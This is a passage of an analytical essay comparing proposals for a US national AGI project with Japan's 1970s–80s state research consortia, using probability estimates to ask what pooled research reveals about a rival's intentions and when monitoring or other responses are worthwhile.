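The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known proposal for an American national project. Its annual report of November 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to reach AGI first. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give the work the highest priority for supplies. Despite the comparison, the recommendation did not call for moving the companies' researchers into a single laboratory. It differed from the Japanese and South Korean programmes in its declared aim of winning a race.

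Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe such a project, building on scenarios by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In their version, the US government seeks a decisive advantage by racing to develop advanced AI and then taking control of AI development worldwide. To succeed, it would have to keep its lead, stop others from stealing the technology, avoid a war, keep control of the AI and turn better AI into power over other states. It would also have to prevent anyone from using that power to take over the country.

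Barnett and Scher see some advantages in a single project. It could apply the same safeguards everywhere, and fewer copies of dangerous models would reach criminals or terrorists. But they rate the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of lasting authoritarian rule as high. These ratings are their judgements and were not calculated from past cases. They are also not neutral between the alternatives, because they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

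The argument about rivals does not depend on favouring a halt. If another government believes that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, it could speed up its own work, sabotage American data centres or attack before the lead is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence rather than a general halt, made a similar objection to a Manhattan-style project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected states to threaten one another's AI projects to stop any one state from dominating, and called this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

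Barnett and Scher point out that such threats would keep the peace only if countries could see and damage each other's projects. Both conditions probably hold while training needs many thousands of advanced chips in large, visible buildings. They might not hold if developers learned to train powerful models with much less equipment. A rival that could no longer see a project's progress might assume the worst.

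A proponent of a national project can argue, with some reason, that American progress would alarm China whether the state or private companies were responsible for it. Barnett and Scher give even the present arrangement, with private companies and light regulation, a medium risk of war. But a declared race for control removes an innocent explanation that a rival might otherwise accept, and it gives the rival's officials a strong argument for a larger budget. American researchers used MITI's plans to argue for larger budgets in 1983, although those plans had promised much less.

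Two years after the commission's report, its proposal has influenced how the American government describes its AI programmes more than how it organises them. The order that created the Genesis Mission compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the mission leaves the most advanced models with competing private companies, spreads much of its money over hundreds of scientific projects and has admitted a foreign partner. The commission had asked Congress to fund a race to AGI, while in 2026 Gil was still asking Congress for a law to put his science programme on a secure footing.

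## What three Japanese projects can show about a rival's intentions

When a state pools its firms' research, observers have to estimate both how likely the programme is to bring dominance and how likely the state is to be seeking it. A state can seek a decisive advantage and fail, or gain a large lead when it only wanted to catch up. Japan's three projects are too few to show how often pooling succeeds. They are more useful as a warning that a government can have many ordinary reasons to pool research.

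### The three projects compared

The entries on the share of research in this table are rough estimates from budgets and staff numbers.

| | VLSI project | Superspeed project | Fifth Generation project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Chips to match IBM's rumoured Future System | A scientific computer of 10 gigaflops | Parallel computers that reason from stored knowledge |
| Position at the start | Behind | Behind, but close | About level in hardware, behind in software |
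| Share of national research pooled | Probably much of the five firms' chip research, but only a ninth of the project's staff shared a laboratory | Small; the supercomputer makers developed their products outside it | Small; about 5 billion yen a year, a fifth of what Fujitsu alone spent on research in 1974 |
| Openness | Mostly closed; American firms could license all patents from 1980 | Published aims, but members hid product knowledge from each other | Open conferences, foreign visitors, free software from 1992 |
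| Competition among members | Direct, in chips and computers | Direct, in supercomputers | Same rivals, but no product at stake |
| Result | Better chip-making equipment and some part in a memory lead of 10 to 15 years | Met its speed target, led to no computer on the market | Working machines that nobody bought |

All three projects had the same sponsor and many of the same members, and each ran for a limited term. The member companies kept developing their own products while they took part. The projects differed most in openness, but the most open, the Fifth Generation project, caused the most alarm. Several American computer scientists attended its third international conference, according to ONRFE's *The 1988 International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems* (1989), a report in a US Navy research bulletin. There they could hear the interim results from the people who had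 produced them.

MITI had hoped that the Fifth Generation project would worry Americans less than its other work. According to MIT Technology Review's account of Callon's book, the ministry liked futuristic research partly because it posed no immediate threat to American trade. When the member companies wanted to move to ordinary workstations, officials insisted on specialized machines because the finance ministry wanted to see hardware for its money. A foreigner could easily have taken this persistence for strategic determination.

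### How often pooling brings dominance

None of the three projects gave Japan a decisive advantage. The VLSI project came closest, but American companies regained first place in semiconductors seven years after losing it. Three failures in three attempts may look like strong evidence that pooling does not work, but they are compatible with a high rate of success. If pooling brings dominance with probability *p* each time, the chance of three failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval:

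(1 − *p*)³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

In other words, pooling could succeed 63 percent of the time and still fail three times running in one such series out of twenty.

The rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely at the start, and then adjusts for the known cases:

estimated rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2).

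With no successes in three cases, the estimate is 1/5, or 20 percent. Counting the VLSI project as a success, because Japan did come to lead in memory chips, doubles the estimate to 2/5, or 40 percent, but historians still disagree about how much the project contributed to that lead. Bringing the upper limit below 10 percent would take 29 failures and no successes.

Even these wide limits are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the three projects are independent. MITI ran all of them within about seventeen years, largely with the same companies. If Japanese firms were unusually bad at sharing knowledge, or MITI was unusually bad at choosing technologies, that would have affected all three results.

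It is also debatable whether the Superspeed project failed. Nakamura and Watanabe (2003), in *Management and the effect of MITIs R&D project*, conclude that there was little need for it, but add that the new chip devices, though unsuitable for computers, later earned large profits in mobile phones and satellite broadcasting equipment. The project did bring a real benefit, but not the one Cray's customers had worried about.

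A larger set of cases gives a very different estimate. Mariko Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* covers 237 government-sponsored consortia between 1959 and 1992, involving 1,171 companies. (She is Branstetter's co-author, not the Sakakibara who described the VLSI laboratory.) She found no clear link between consortia and an industry's competitiveness. In 398 survey replies, research managers mostly named intangible benefits, such as training researchers, and did not consider the consortia critical to their companies' competitive position.

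If the VLSI project were the only success among the 237, the rule of succession would give 2/239, or less than 1 percent. That is surely too low for a major strategic programme, because most of these consortia were small and nobody expected them to dominate anything. In Branstetter and Sakakibara's data for 1980 to 1992, the average consortium had a budget of 9.6 billion yen at 1990 prices, less than a fifth of what the Fifth Generation project cost. The Japanese record supports estimates from about 1 to 40 percent, depending on which cases an analyst thinks are comparable.

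The larger data set still helps show how much pooling typically adds. Mariko Sakakibara reports that taking part in one more project a year raised a company's patents per unit of research spending by 4 to 8 percent, and that a study of American consortia found similar results. Companies outside the consortia also took out more patents in the chosen fields after a project began. Knowledge may have leaked to them, or the government may have chosen fields that were already growing, in which case a country could do well after pooling its research without the pooling having contributed much.

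### How often pooling signals a bid

There seems to be no count of how many pooled programmes were bids for a decisive advantage. Such a count would be hard to make because governments seldom announce that aim and may change it during a programme. But an observer can still ask how much more common pooling is among governments making such a bid than among those that are not.

Japanese companies often pooled their research for reasons unrelated to dominance. The government had to phase out subsidies to individual companies as Japan prepared to join the developed economies, so after 1961 companies that wanted large research subsidies had to form consortia. They also had few other ways to learn from each other. Large Japanese companies offered lifetime employment, so researchers seldom moved to a competitor, while American engineers carried knowledge with them when they changed jobs. Mergers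 were rare, and universities had weak links with industry. Joint laboratories, which looked like an extraordinary measure to Americans, partly replaced the contacts that American companies got from the labour market.

The following example shows what this means for the inference. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that 10 percent of large state technology programmes are bids for a decisive advantage and that the rest are attempts to catch up. Suppose also that 80 percent of the bids pool research, compared with 50 percent of the catch-up projects. Among 10,000 programmes, the numbers would be:

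| Invented numbers | Bids | Catch-up projects | Share that are bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Those that pool research | 800 | 4,500 | 15% |
| Those that also show a sign seen in 60% of bids and 5% of catch-up projects | 480 | 225 | 68% |

Pooling raises the probability of a bid only from 10 to 15 percent, because many catch-up projects also pool. The extra sign is twelve times as common among bids as among catch-up projects, and finding it raises the probability to 68 percent. If the observer looks for this sign and does not find it, the probability falls to about 7 percent.

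The same calculation works with odds, which makes it easier to see what each assumption does:

odds of a bid = (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × (0.80 ÷ 0.50) × (0.60 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.1 to 1.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If only 1 percent of programmes are bids, the same two observations raise the probability that a given programme is a bid to 16 percent, and if 30 percent are bids, they raise it to 89 percent. Two analysts could therefore agree about everything they see in a rival's programme and still disagree about how likely it is to be a bid.

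Multiplying in this way also requires the signs to be independent. Suppose the extra sign is secrecy, and military programmes tend both to pool research and to keep it secret, even when they are only trying to catch up. An observer who already knew that the research was pooled would then learn less from its secrecy. If secrecy were three times as common among pooled bids as among pooled catch-up projects, the probability would be 35 percent instead of 68.

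TRON, another case in Callon's history, casts doubt on the assumption that bids usually involve open pooling. It was a Japanese project to replace the standard design of personal computers, which Microsoft and Intel controlled. Callon writes that it was deliberately aimed at breaking their hold on the world market. Although TRON was the most direct Japanese challenge to American computing, it looked the least like a state programme, because companies organised and paid for it themselves, with limited help from MITI. They did so because an official consortium would have made the trade dispute with the United States worse.

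TRON was an attempt to win a market rather than to gain a lead that rivals could not close, and the evidence for MITI's motives here comes from one historian. But governments that expect foreigners to watch for pooling have a reason to avoid it. If 40 percent of bids for such a lead pooled openly, compared with 50 percent of catch-up projects, seeing a public consortium would lower the probability of a bid from 10 to 8 percent.

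### Signs that might discriminate

A sign of a rival's intentions is informative only if a government that merely wants to catch up would seldom show it. The Japanese cases suggest that secrecy is a weaker sign than it looks. The VLSI association would not let Tarui describe its laboratory in Washington, but its secrets were ordinary commercial ones. Openness does not prove that a programme is harmless either. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, a favourable evaluation, points out that the project's committees and conferences gathered information from around the world and passed it quickly to Japanese companies.

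Secrecy is even weaker evidence in a state that keeps most things secret. If 60 percent of its bids were secret but so were 40 percent of its catch-up projects, secrecy would raise the estimate in the example only from 15 percent to 21 percent. A change in behaviour would probably be more informative, such as researchers who had published regularly all stopping at about the same time. But private AI companies also stop publishing to protect their products, so an observer would want to know whether the government had asked them to stop.

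Moving staff away from products is a better sign because it costs a company sales. In Japan, the companies lent researchers for only a few years, while their product teams carried on. Kiyonori Sakakibara, who studied the VLSI laboratory, thinks its time limit kept the cooperation from turning into collusion in the product market. A government that wanted a lasting advantage would have had little reason to disband its best team after four years. In AI, a transfer may be hard to recognise because the same people often develop both the models that companies sell and the more advanced ones that a government might want.

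In AI, the most informative sign of a rival's intentions would probably be computing power diverted from commercial use. A company that gives up paying customers to run a state project loses money immediately, which a government trying to strengthen its industry would not normally want. Japan and South Korea, by contrast, are paying for extra computing power for their companies. However, a company may also divert chips from customers for a few months to train its next product, so the diversion would be a strong sign only if it was large and lasted a long time, or if the state had ordered it.

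It is uncertain how much of this an outsider could see. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them recommend watching chips, because they are physical objects that few companies can supply. One also warns that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what is running in it, so a foreign analyst might notice a large new site and still not know whether it was serving customers.

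The last candidate is state spending above that of private rivals. Japan in the 1980s did not look like a bidder by this test. Saxonhouse, an economist at the University of Michigan, noted that Japan devoted about the same share of its national product to research as the United States and Germany, but the Japanese government's share was uniquely small. Today's Japanese and South Korean AI programmes also spend far less than the large American companies.

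Spending is easier to observe than intentions, but foreign estimates of it are often poor. Creative Computing (1984) put the cost of the Superspeed project at about $300 million, 50 percent more than the figure on the previous year's Los Alamos charts. Even scholars with Japanese records can seem to disagree. Mariko Sakakibara puts the cost of the VLSI project at 130 billion yen, of which the state paid 22 percent, while most sources give about 70 billion and 43 percent. Both imply that the state paid about 29 billion yen. Sakakibara's figures cover 1975 to 1985, so her total probably includes company spending after the joint laboratory closed.

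In 2018 METI compared Chinese chip policy with the VLSI association. Subsidies to Chinese chip companies averaged 2.5 percent of their sales between 2009 and 2017, and ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 percent. METI estimated that subsidies to the association and its five members were at most 0.3 to 0.5 percent of sales. The Chinese figures exclude the state's investment funds, which were much larger. The national chip fund had 138.7 billion yuan ($20.6 billion), about seventy times what the whole VLSI project had cost in dollars, without adjusting for inflation. Local governments had set up more funds, with budgets of about 333 billion yuan ($49.4 billion).

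The comparison of subsidies exaggerates the difference, because METI divided the Japanese subsidies by the companies' entire sales rather than their chip sales alone. METI also had to estimate the subsidies from the "miscellaneous income" in the companies' accounts, because Japanese rules did not require companies to report subsidies separately. It also had some interest in making its predecessor's policy look modest. But the investment funds are so large that China was very likely giving its chip industry far more state support than Japan had.

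METI's concern here was excess capacity, meaning that subsidised factories would produce more than the world could buy. It did not conclude that China was seeking a decisive advantage. It also noted that the five Japanese companies' return on assets had stayed above 6 percent after the VLSI project, in contrast to recent Chinese results. Low returns could be a sign of strategic intent, since a state that accepts them for years may have aims other than profit. But companies trying to catch up in an expensive industry would also be expected to have low returns. The Chinese figures show that the state was determined, but not whether it was seeking a decisive advantage or trying to end its dependence on foreign chips, because the early years of either effort would look much the same.

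### Objections to the comparison

People still discuss these three projects partly because the alarm about them was exaggerated, so it may be unfair to use them as evidence that such alarms are usually wrong. This objection is right about the success rate. Adding the Manhattan Project as a success raises the rule-of-succession estimate from 20 to 33 percent, or to 50 percent if the VLSI project also counts as a success. The objection weakens the evidence about motives less. Companies formed consortia because they wanted subsidies, which is an ordinary reason to pool resources regardless of how the cases were chosen.

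The Manhattan Project is also the best argument for taking pooled programmes seriously. The United States brought scientists, companies and the military together in secret and built a weapon that no other country had. A foreign official who dismissed the project in 1943 because large state projects usually disappoint would have been badly wrong. The results probably differed partly because the physicists knew roughly how a bomb would work, while ICOT's researchers had no comparable understanding of how common sense works.

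The Soviet bomb shows more clearly why a rival's catch-up project may not be reassuring. The Soviet Union was only trying to match the United States, but its success in 1949 ended the American monopoly. Spying helped the Soviet project, and in Hatz's summary, Ord argues from this history that key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind even with security as strict as at Los Alamos. If that is true of AI, secret projects may be less likely to produce a lasting lead than their sponsors hope.

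The nuclear cases also have limits. Hatz notes that one of the reviewed studies warns against drawing conclusions from a single case, and that private companies dominate AI development, whereas the state controlled nuclear technology early on. AI also has uses throughout the economy, so improving factories is a believable reason for a government to pool AI research, though it would not have been one for secretly enriching uranium.

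Japan's position as an American ally with commercial aims also matters. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) go further in *Japan's technology policy*, saying that the Fifth Generation project was meant to benefit the international community and that industrial competitiveness was never its goal. The planners had written about Japan's "bargaining power", so this claim is hard to accept entirely, but the project's openness supports a weaker version of it.

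The initial estimate of how likely a bid is should be higher for a military rival than it was for Japan. The signs may also be less informative, because a military rival has reasons to hide even a defensive programme. The Japanese cases can still show that a consortium, an ambitious plan and a large published budget are not enough to prove that a state's intentions are harmful, but they cannot show that a hostile state's intentions are harmless. Hatz similarly defends the nuclear analogy, arguing that a comparison can warn against mistakes even when the two technologies are too different to copy a policy from one to the other.

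The most serious objection is that AI may speed up its own development. In memory chips, each new generation gave rivals another chance. If the best AI model helps its owner build the next one faster, a rival may not get that chance. Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected something similar from reasoning machines in 1983. They were wrong mainly because the machines did not work, so the argument is much stronger for machines that do work.

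Still, faster progress does not automatically make a lead decisive. Suppose laboratory A is one year ahead of laboratory B, and research goes twice as fast once a laboratory's own AI reaches a certain level. When A reaches it, A does two years' worth of work in the next year while B does one, so the gap grows from one year's work to two. But B then reaches the same level and speeds up too, so it is still only one year behind on the calendar. A's lead is decisive only if A can use its greater ability during that year to stop B, for example by military means or by cutting off its chips. Barnett and Scher list how to measure an American lead as an open research question, so even the leader might not know how far ahead it was.

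### False alarms and missed warnings

A government does not need to be certain of a bid before it responds. It can compare the cost of responding to a bid that does not exist, *F*, with the net benefit of responding to a real one, *M*. If *p* is the probability of a bid, a response is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

The right threshold therefore depends on the response. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that closer monitoring would waste 1 unit after a false alarm and save 19 if the bid were real. Monitoring would be worthwhile if the probability of a real bid were above 5 percent. An attack on the rival's data centres might do 80 units of harm after a false alarm and bring a net benefit of only 20 if the bid were real, because it could fail or start a war. It would be worthwhile only above 80 percent. At the 15 percent in the earlier example, and even at 68, the government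 should monitor but not attack.

The false alarm of the 1980s did little harm, and some of the research it helped to fund was useful anyway. A false alarm about AI could do much more harm if a government responded with sabotage or declared a race, since starting a race over a harmless programme could create the danger the government had feared. Hatz reviews a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and in which more investment in safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

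Missing a real bid could be far worse than losing a chip market, and waiting for conclusive evidence is risky if the leader is gaining ability quickly. This is a good reason to prepare early, mainly with measures that would still be useful if the rival turned out to be harmless, such as better intelligence on chips and data centres and stronger protection for a country's own models. Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance.

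Too much protection can also make rivals more suspicious. Barnett and Scher write that mutual deterrence would require security strong enough to keep AI models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress. That balance probably couldn't be maintained for long, since improvements that kept out criminals would also keep out governments. Agreed inspections would be a safer way to let a rival see in, but the country that was behind would have to accept the terms. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, the Soviets saw it as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.
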